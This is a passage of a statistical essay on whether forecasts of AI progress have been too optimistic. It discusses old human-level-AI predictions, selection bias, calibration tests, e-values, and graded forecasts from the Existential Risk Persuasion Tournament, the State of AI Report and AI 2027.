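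More updates about the same event wouldn't help much in a test for optimism. Once the outcome is known, the changes in probability add up to the outcome minus the first probability, because the intermediate values cancel. The total is the same for 20 updates as for one. The extra updates could reveal overreaction or slow updating, but the analyst would need many different events to measure optimism. Checking after every update also requires a measure of evidence that remains valid under repeated checks, such as e-values.

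An update can increase a forecaster's uncertainty, because the theory constrains only the average change. In answer to a reader's question, AI Futures Project said that a year of new data should reduce its uncertainty about the date of the automated coder on average, but could easily increase it. If progress looks slower than expected, for example, the plausible dates may spread over many more years.

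Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of many users, publishes forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. A combined date can change because different people took part, even if nobody changed their mind. An analyst would need to follow the same users over time to separate changes in who took part from changes in what people believed.

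The date of a forecast also matters. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the timeline of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario he co-wrote, was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. An analyst who treated the scenario as Kokotajlo's forecast on the day of publication could miss a revision he had made since the writing began. Forecasters could avoid this by publishing dated probabilities for many separate milestones, each with several fixed deadlines.

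## Old predictions of human-level AI and the problem of selection, 2012 to 2016

Most early predictions about AI gave a single date for the arrival of human-level AI. Many of those dates passed without it, and critics often conclude that AI researchers are habitual optimists. The old predictions are a poor sample for testing this because optimists were probably more likely to make and publish them, and because analysts graded them before human-level AI had arrived.

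### Ninety-five predicted dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had compiled it by searching the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year given a 50% chance if it named one, and the median expert's date if it came from a group of experts. If a prediction was about partial AI or superintelligence instead of human-level AI, he used its date without adjustment.

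These rules can distort what people meant. The research group AI Impacts pointed out in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that they could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not. On the same cleaned data, the median prediction was 2030 under Armstrong's rules and 2037 under AI Impacts' rule. People also had different events in mind. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) quotes one researcher who meant a machine that processes information on the same principles as a human, and another who preferred to ask when machines could do about 80% of human jobs.

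The 95 predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. If two people predict dates fifty years apart, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more, so the forecasts were noisy. But their disagreement alone can't show whether they were too early or too late on average.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that predictions clustered between 16 and 25 years in the future. That range included 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). One proposed explanation is that such a date makes the predictor's work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their current career. Another theory, that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, fit the data poorly. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

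A forecaster who always says "twenty years" isn't necessarily biased, because if an event has the same chance of happening every year, the median wait for it never changes. AI Impacts makes the same general point. The cluster is still suspicious, because evidence about AI changed a great deal over those decades and one would expect the predicted waits to change too.

### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" predictions were apparently those labelled "expert authority", which described how the person had reached the prediction. The label covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Predictions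 that experts based on a model or an argument went into the other group, so Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and at least three others appeared in both.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that experts still seem to be poor predictors of AI timelines. He cited their disagreement with one another, the many failed predictions, and psychological research suggesting that expertise is hard to develop in this area. In that research, experts do best when they quickly learn whether they were right, which hardly ever happens to people who predict human-level AI.

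Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictors' fields.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions no longer look alike. The people working most directly on human-level AI expected it much sooner than outsiders did, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

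### Michie's survey and early optimism

Some early predictions were certainly too hopeful. Muehlhauser traced many of them to their original sources in a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would cause an explosive development in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine far more intelligent than any human to 1994, give or take ten years.

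AI Impacts' cleaned dataset contains six predictions from before 1980, and in all six the predicted wait for human-level AI was shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had been equally likely to fall on either side of the median, the chance of all six falling below it would be 1 in 64, or 1.6%. This sign test on the predicted waits assumes that the six predictions were independent, which is doubtful because the field was small and its leading figures knew one another's views.

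A survey from the same period gives a different impression. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. By 2022, fifty years had passed without human-level AI, so the largest group was right.

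Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* gives the number polled as 67. Either figure is far larger than the eleven other pre-1980 predictions in MIRI's original collection. That collection included the survey, but apparently only as two entries, one of them an accidental duplicate. Dozens of researchers, most of whom expected human-level AI to take a long time, therefore had little more weight in the collection than one optimistic forecaster.

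Grace puts the survey's median at 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys. This may be too high, because respondents had only a few options and someone who expected AI in 35 years may have chosen 50. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, which is still no more optimistic than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys.

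The survey contradicts the claim that AI researchers have always expected success in about twenty years. But it doesn't show what they believed in the 1950s and 1960s, and by 1972 they had seen years of disappointing progress. Muehlhauser's history also fits the claim poorly: he places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and found only three published individual predictions of human-level AI in the collection between 1971 and 1992. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs that imitated specialists at narrow tasks.

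Some of the most famous quotations are also unreliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found many other errors in the article.

Sceptics were harder to include in a list of dates. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came, but he gave no year to record. John McCarthy, an AI pioneer, said in 1977 that AI would take between five and 500 years. Armstrong's midpoint rule would turn this into a prediction for 2229, although McCarthy was clearly saying that he didn't know.

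### Who makes predictions, and which ones get published

AI Impacts identified two selection effects that could make a collection of predictions too optimistic. One is that people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to specialise in it. The experts would then give earlier dates than equally knowledgeable people chosen at random.

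The data are consistent with this selection effect. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* adds that the most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years, while the least optimistic differed by sixty or more. But AGI researchers might give earlier dates because they know more about the subject. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* therefore treats the gap of roughly two decades as a probable upper limit on the selection effect.

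The other effect is that people are more likely to publish a prediction if they expect AI soon. Someone who expects it in ten years has an exciting and urgent claim to make, while someone who expects it in a century may see no reason to write about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it. If each author expects AI in the middle of a decade, the five published predictions will average 2025, although the average for all ten authors is 2050.

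The person compiling a list of predictions can add to the selection problem. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029. The original dataset counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

AI Impacts estimated the publication effect by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. Four of the seven comparisons gave a clear difference. The survey median was 7, 11 and 23 years later in three of them and 2 years earlier in the fourth. In the other three comparisons, the survey fell within the range of the public statements. AI Impacts concluded that publication makes the median date less than a decade too early, but it matched the groups only roughly.

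A survey can also attract unrepresentative people, but its organisers know whom they invited. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues could therefore check for participation bias in their 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Nobody can make the same check on volunteered predictions, because there is no invitation list to show who didn't make one.

A simple calculation shows how much selection can matter. Suppose the dates predicted by an unbiased group are scattered normally around the actual date, with a standard deviation σ of 3 years. If everyone publishes, the average error will be close to zero. If only the more optimistic half publishes, the record contains only the positive half of the distribution, which has an average of

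σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ.

The published predictions would therefore be about 2.4 years too optimistic on average, even though the group is unbiased. They would also look more precise than they are, with a standard deviation of 1.8 years instead of 3. Ten published predictions would all be too early, giving a p-value of 0.001 in a sign test. Collecting more published predictions would lower the p-value further, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the group is biased.

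Real selection is probably weaker. If everyone in the optimistic half published but only half of the others did, the average error would be 0.8 years. But the effect grows in proportion to the spread of opinion, and people disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. With a standard deviation of 20 years, the same selection would make the published record about five years too optimistic, which is compatible with AI Impacts' estimate.

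### Predictions that have expired

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed when Armstrong and Sotala wrote. A sign test on these would be meaningless, despite a p-value of about 1 in 33,000, because an expired prediction of something that hasn't happened can only have been too early. Predictions of later dates might prove right or too cautious, but nobody could grade them yet. Any list of graded predictions of human-level AI was therefore bound to look optimistic.

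Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed predictions gave waiting times similar to those in the whole collection, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that this doesn't follow, because predictions with short waiting times expire first and so are overrepresented among the failures.

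Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with the 10-year and 20-year predictions from 1990 and the 10-year predictions from 2000. Half of the failed predictions are 10-year ones and only a sixth are 30-year ones. The failed predictions average 16.7 years, compared with 20 years for all the predictions.

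If the failures and the whole collection look alike, the recent predictions must differ from the older ones. AI Impacts also directly compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found similar waiting times. The largest gap between the two distributions was about 15 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Forecasts of many separate events are easier to grade fairly, because an analyst can take every forecast that was due by a chosen date, including those whose events came early or still haven't happened. Leaving out the overdue events would make the forecaster look more cautious than they were, because the longest delays would be missing from the record. Adding forecasts that aren't yet due, but only those whose events have already happened, would have the same effect, because every addition would be an early arrival.

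### Using forecasts that are still open

An overdue forecast gives only a lower limit on its error. If an event was due three years ago and still hasn't happened, the error will be at least +3 years. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics developed for data such as patients' lifetimes, can combine these limits with exact errors.

The method calculates a likelihood, which measures how probable the record would be for each possible bias b. For an event that has happened, the analyst uses the probability density of the error. For an event that hasn't happened, the analyst uses the survival probability, which is the chance that the error will exceed its present lower limit. If the outcomes are independent, the likelihood is the product of these terms:

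L(b) = [product of f(eᵢ − b) over events that have happened] × [product of S(cⱼ − b) over open forecasts].

Here eᵢ is a known error, and cⱼ is today's date minus the predicted date. The function f is the density of the noise, and S(x) is the probability that the noise exceeds x.

For example, an analyst in 2026 has three forecasts by the same person, and assumes normal noise with a standard deviation of 3 years:

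- Event A was due in 2024 and happened in 2023, so its error is −1 year.
- Event B was due in 2023 and hasn't happened, so its error is more than +3 years.
- Event C is due in 2030 and hasn't happened, so its error is more than −4 years.

| Possible bias (years) | A: density | B: survival probability | C: survival probability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.126 | 0.048 | 0.748 | 0.005 |
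| 0 | 0.126 | 0.159 | 0.909 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.369 | 0.977 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.631 | 0.996 | 0.021 |

The likelihood is highest at a bias of about 2.1 years. An analyst who used only event A would have estimated a bias of −1 year. One who also counted B as exactly three years late, as if it had happened in 2026, and ignored C would have found an average error of +1 year. Both estimates are lower because they ignore the possibility that B will be much more than three years late.

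This is still very weak evidence of optimism. The record is only 1.6 times as likely with a bias of 2.1 years as with no bias, and an approximate 90% interval for the bias runs from −1.4 to 6.0 years. Event C adds almost no information, because most of its possible errors have not been ruled out. Without it, the best estimate would fall from 2.1 to 2.0 years.

When waiting times differ greatly, the same formula works with the logarithm of the slip ratio. The lower limit for an open forecast is then the logarithm of the ratio of the time waited so far to the predicted wait. In either version, the analyst must choose the date for checking the record without regard to how the forecasts are doing. The method also assumes that every event will eventually happen. It would be wrong to treat a cancelled product as merely late, and if an event may never happen, the survival probability has to include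 that chance.

### Why 95 predictions are not 95 outcomes

The likelihood formula multiplies probabilities, so it is valid only if the outcomes are independent. All 95 predictions are about the same event, so if human-level AI arrives unexpectedly early or late, all 95 errors will shift in the same direction.

Suppose eleven people predict human-level AI, one every two years from 1960 to 1980. Each knows that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving per year and gives the correct median, twenty years ahead. If the predictions had independent outcomes, the chance that all eleven dates would pass without AI would be 1 in 2,048. But all eleven will pass without AI if it hasn't arrived by 2000, the last of the dates. In 1960, the chance of that is 25%, because the chance of no arrival halves every twenty years. The other ten failures add no evidence once we know that AI hadn't arrived by 2000.

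If uncertainty about when AI will arrive adds as much variance to the errors as disagreement between forecasters does, any two errors will have a correlation of 0.5. The 95 predictions then have an effective sample size of about two.

The 95 predictions represented fewer than 95 separate opinions. AI Impacts removed duplicates, summaries of surveys, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, among other entries. After it added some missing predictions, the collection had 65. Muehlhauser found that 46 of these came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created. Contractors working with MIRI had also assembled the original collection. Muehlhauser suspects that collectors from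 other circles, such as machine learning researchers, might have found quite different predictions.

A broader search would give a better picture of past opinion, but the analyst would still have only one outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

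## Testing forecasts stated as probabilities, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, tournaments and surveys have asked forecasters for the probability that a particular event will happen by a particular deadline. Their questions cover many separate events, some of which resolve within a year or two, whereas the old predictions of human-level AI all concerned the same event and could supply only one outcome. A forecaster who gives each of many events an 80% chance expects about one in five of them not to happen.

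Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, published five forecasts of this kind for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Each described a task that she was fairly sure AI systems couldn't yet do, and she gave them about an 80% chance of doing it by 31 December. The tasks included organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests and solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. She expected to get four of the five forecasts right.

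### Counting misses against stated probabilities

Suppose three of the five events don't happen. If Cotra had given each a 50% chance, this would be no evidence of optimism, because three or more misses in five would occur half the time. At 80%, misses should be rarer. A forecaster is calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. For five calibrated forecasts with independent outcomes, the chance of three or more misses is

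10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058.

This result falls just short of significance at the 5% level. Four misses would give a p-value of 0.007. The sign test is the same calculation with every probability set to 50%.

When the probabilities differ, an analyst can compare the number of events the forecaster expected with the number that happened. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Then

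Z = Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ) / √[Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

The numerator is positive when fewer events happened than the forecaster expected, which indicates optimism if the events are advances. The denominator is the standard deviation of the numerator, because a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p) and the variances of independent outcomes add. In a long record of calibrated forecasts, Z is approximately normal, so a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

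Bröcker (2020), in *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, subtracts in the other order and shows that the outcomes don't have to be fully independent. Among other conditions, each probability must be correct given everything that happened before, and each forecast must resolve before the forecaster makes the next one. Daily forecasts of tomorrow's weather meet the second condition, but Cotra's five forecasts don't, because she made them together and they share a deadline.

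The Z statistic, which divides the number of misses above expectation by its standard deviation, is unreliable in short records. If three of five forecasts made at 80% miss, that is two more misses than expected, so Z is 2/√0.8 = 2.24, and the normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.013. The exact binomial p-value is 0.058. The two differ because the approximation uses a smooth curve, while the number of misses in five forecasts can take only six values.

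Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey of 421 people. The median respondent gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 30% in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% in autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. Under these forecasts, the chance of three increases is 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65, or 0.117, if the outcomes are independent, and it could be as high as 0.30 if the ratings tended to rise together. The Z statistic of −1.76 (p = 0.039) therefore overstates the evidence that the forecasts were too cautious.

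Moderate optimism is still hard to detect. If events that a forecaster puts at 80% happen 60% of the time, an exact test would detect the optimism in about 79% of records with 29 independent forecasts. The test would require at least ten misses.

The total can also hide mistakes in opposite directions. Cotra listed five other tasks that she thought AI systems would still be unable to do, again with about 80% confidence. A test for optimism counts each of these as a success with a 20% chance, so her ten forecasts together imply five successes. If three of the likely events fail and three of the unlikely ones happen, there will be five successes and Z will be zero. But six of her ten forecasts would be wrong, when she expected two. A calibrated forecaster would get six or more wrong only 0.6% of the time, so this result would suggest overconfidence but not optimism.

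Bröcker's full test is designed to detect such patterns. It sorts the forecasts from least to most probable, adds up the differences between outcome and probability one at a time, and uses the running total farthest from zero. In the example, the running total reaches +2 after the five unlikely events and then returns to zero. This test also requires a large sample, so it would be unreliable with ten forecasts.

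### Why yearly checks raise false alarms

The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test on a record whose length the analyst chose in advance. If the analyst repeats the test every year as the record grows, each extra test gives a calibrated forecaster another chance to look optimistic through bad luck.

Suppose each year adds the same number of independent forecasts, enough for Z to be roughly normal, and an analyst tests the whole record every year. A calibrated forecaster has about a 13% chance of failing at least once in the first five tests and about a 17% chance in the first ten. If the testing never stops, a false alarm is eventually certain.

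The same thing happens without a formal schedule if critics wait for a bad year before they calculate anything, because they have then used the results to choose when to stop the record. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, point out that forecasting is sequential by nature, while the classical tests are valid only for an evaluation period fixed beforehand. They propose e-values, which remain valid whenever the analyst decides to stop.

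### A bet against the forecaster

An e-value can be read as the winnings from a fair bet against a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that the stated probabilities are correct, and a sceptic starts with $1 to bet against it. For an event with stated probability p, the sceptic chooses an alternative probability q in advance. The money is then multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. If p is correct, the expected multiplier is

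p × (q/p) + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1,

so the sceptic can't expect to gain or lose.

Suppose a forecaster always says 80% and the sceptic uses 50% as the alternative. A miss multiplies the money by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a hit multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The table shows five forecasts that resolve one after another.

| Forecast | Outcome | Multiplier | Sceptic's money ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
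| 1 | Miss | 2.5 | 2.50 |
| 2 | Miss | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | Hit | 0.625 | 3.91 |
| 4 | Miss | 2.5 | 9.77 |
| 5 | Miss | 2.5 | 24.41 |

If the forecaster is calibrated, the sceptic has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Otherwise the sceptic could stop at $20 and end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The analyst can therefore check the balance after every forecast and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as it reaches $20, which here happens at the fifth forecast. With three misses and two hits instead, the sceptic would have only $6.10.

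The drawback of this freedom is a weaker result from the same data. Arnold and colleagues explain that dividing 1 by an e-value gives a conservative p-value, which here is 0.041. The ordinary test gives 0.007 for the same four misses if the analyst decided beforehand to stop at five forecasts. In their simulations, though, e-values had power competitive with that of existing methods that don't allow repeated checks.

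The sceptic must choose the alternative probability before seeing the outcomes, because picking the best one afterwards would make the bet unfair. A poor choice made in advance only reduces the test's power. With an alternative of 60%, four misses and a hit would turn $1 into $12, which isn't enough to reject the forecasts. With 20%, they would turn it into $64.

If the events really happen half the time, the sceptic typically needs about 13 forecasts to turn $1 into $20. If they happen 60% of the time, the sceptic needs about 35. Against a calibrated forecaster who missed two forecasts in ten, the sceptic's dollar would shrink to 15 cents.

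Arnold and colleagues designed similar bets for forecasts that give a whole distribution of possible outcomes. If such forecasts are calibrated, the outcomes should be spread evenly over the forecaster's percentiles, so a tenth of them should fall above the 90th. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, used e-values to compare rival probability forecasts, with data from Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich.

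Multiplying the results is valid only if each bet is still fair given the earlier outcomes. That condition may not hold for a list of forecasts with a shared deadline, because one general slowdown could cause several misses at once. The sceptic could instead bet separately on each forecast and take the average, which has an expected value of $1 however the outcomes are related. But four misses and a hit would then average $2.13, and five misses would give only $2.50. Without an assumption about dependence, a single year's list of this kind can't produce a significant result.

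### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes one of the larger tests of probability forecasts about AI. Between June and October 2022, the institute asked 169 people to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

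The AI outcomes surprised both groups. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks (standard tests) and at the Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
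| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The calculations below depend on what the three benchmark figures mean. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, shows that participants gave distributions of possible scores for MATH and MMLU, so 9.3% is most naturally read as the probability of a MATH score at least as high as the one achieved. If it was instead the probability of a narrow range around that score, it could be small even for a very good forecast, and the calculations wouldn't apply.

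On the first reading, and if the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probability of results this high on all four was

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003.

For the experts, the product is 0.002. These numbers exaggerate the evidence, because a product of several probabilities is small even when nothing surprising has happened. Four results exactly at a forecaster's medians would give 0.5⁴, or 0.06. Fisher's standard method for combining p-values corrects for this. With four independent p-values whose product is P, and with L = −ln P, the combined p-value is

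P × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6).

This gives 0.008 for the superforecasters and 0.13 for the experts. The superforecasters were significantly too cautious, but the experts' record could plausibly be bad luck.

Independence is doubtful, however, because the same advances in language models can raise scores on all four tests. At the other extreme, the outcomes could be so closely linked that the three likelier ones always happened whenever the least likely one did. The superforecasters' probability for all four would then be 0.023, the figure for the Olympiad alone and the highest it could be under any dependence. But a test based on the most surprising of four results must also correct for selecting that result. Multiplying 0.023 by four, which is valid however the outcomes are linked, gives a p-value of 0.09. The evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI is therefore between suggestive and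 strong.

Steinhardt, who had been commissioning forecasts of AI benchmarks since 2021, found one source of the superforecasters' caution. In July 2022, a system called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters failed to anticipate this and gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%, though they later raised their forecasts. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better partly because they heard about Minerva in time.

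Forecasters on Hypermind, a crowd forecasting site, had made a bigger mistake a year earlier, predicting a MATH score of 12.7% by mid-2022 when the actual score was 50.3%. Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for mid-2023. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so he slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. Two outcomes can't establish that he was calibrated, but they show that not all forecasters were cautious about benchmarks, even in 2022.

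### Too hopeful about climate technology

The superforecasters who underestimated AI were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

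The experts were even further off, predicting $3.50 for hydrogen and 0.60 million tonnes for carbon removal. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Neither group had a single bias that an analyst could measure in one field and use to correct forecasts in the other.

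Expecting little change was often a good strategy across the tournament. Individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, or another that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Someone who habitually expects too little change will score well on such questions, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether a forecaster is biased about AI.

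### A scorecard without probabilities

The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. Of the 69 predictions they have graded from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. They never edit the original wording, and they publish a reason for each grade.

This is a long record by the standards of AI forecasting, but its calibration can't be tested because the predictions have no stated probabilities. If the forecasters considered each prediction 50% likely, they should have expected 34.5 hits, and the actual total of 33 is unremarkable. If they considered each 60% likely, they should have expected 41.4, and 33 or fewer would be significant evidence of overprediction (p = 0.03, assuming independence). Counting partial hits as hits would raise the total to 46, which would no longer be evidence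 of overprediction.

Partial hits have also become more common. They made up eight of the 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024 and five of the ten from 2025. The 2025 predictions scored 20% counting only full hits and 45% with half credit for partial hits. The authors grade the predictions themselves, so they advise readers to treat partial hits with suspicion.

Several misses were forecasts that came true late. In 2018, the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. In 2023, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which happened after the deadline. Both errors were optimistic, but what they call their worst recent miss was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots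 would trail off. A list of hits and misses doesn't show the direction of each error, so an analyst would have to read each prediction.

The forecasters believe they are better at predicting technology and companies than deals and governments. Counting partly correct predictions as half, they scored 75% on industry and 38% on investment. These scores come from only 14 predictions. Seven of the ten industry predictions were fully correct, compared with one of the four investment predictions. If those eight hits were distributed at random among the 14 predictions, investment would get one or none 17% of the time.

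### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

The survey of 421 people also asked for numerical forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited most of the respondents through social media and its newsletter. Half of them thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so one might have expected their forecasts to be too optimistic.

| Quantity | Value given at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
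|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
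| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median respondent overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern about technology, badly underestimated Cybench scores and revenue, and was almost exactly right on two benchmarks. Four of the five benchmark forecasts were too low, though two were only slightly low. A sign test for excessive caution gives a p-value of 0.19.

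Cotra took the same survey and placed third, but her benchmark errors mostly went the other way. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she says she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score from about 2% to about 24%. Respondents who answered after the announcement could take it into account.

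Cotra's revenue forecast of $17 billion was much too low. Part of the error may have come from the survey, whose organisers gave a starting figure of about $4.5 billion for the end of 2024. A friend of Cotra's later estimated $6.4 billion. Epoch AI reached the same total and found that the original figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August. If Cotra had applied the same growth factor to $6.4 billion, she would have predicted about $24 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly half the shortfall. The rest came from faster growth than she expected.

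*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the actual pace of change in 2025 with the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. On its scale, 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 0.65. If that pace had applied throughout, developments would take about 1.5 times as long as predicted, a slip ratio of 1.5.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October rather than in June, as predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

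The overall figure also depends on how the authors combined their predictions. They averaged within categories, such as computing power and revenue, and then across categories. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean pace of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The authors rejected this method because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they consider less informative about AI capabilities. This reason is sensible, but they gave it after the outcomes were known, and the implied slip ratio ranges from about 1.2 to 1.5 depending on the method.

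On METR's coding measurements, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on their published graph, which contained an error. A test of the public forecast should use 0.66, because readers saw the graph, and a test of what the model implied should use 1.04.

Sometimes the estimate of the starting point was revised too. AI Futures Project graded AI's contribution to the speed of AI research as behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025. In a reply to a reader, it said that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year, and that the grade was arguably too harsh. The contribution had grown during the year, but from a lower level than AI Futures Project had assumed.

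The survey median, Cotra and *AI 2027* all underestimated revenue, and the survey median and *AI 2027* both overestimated SWE-bench scores. The three revenue errors are weaker evidence than independent errors would be, because one unexpected year of sales caused all three. A single correction for optimism about AI is also hard to justify, because the revenue and SWE-bench errors were in opposite directions. Reducing every forecast by a third would have made the revenue forecasts less accurate and changed the survey's SWE-bench forecast from 7 points too high to 22 points too low.

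## What AI developers predicted and what happened, 2023 to 2026

People at AI companies also make predictions, mostly in interviews, essays and social media posts. They know more than outside forecasters about unreleased systems, but they rarely give a probability or explain what would count as success. Whether a prediction is a hit or a miss can therefore depend on how an analyst reads it. Some of the companies' technical forecasts don't have this problem, including several that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in March 2023.

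### Forecasts from scaling laws

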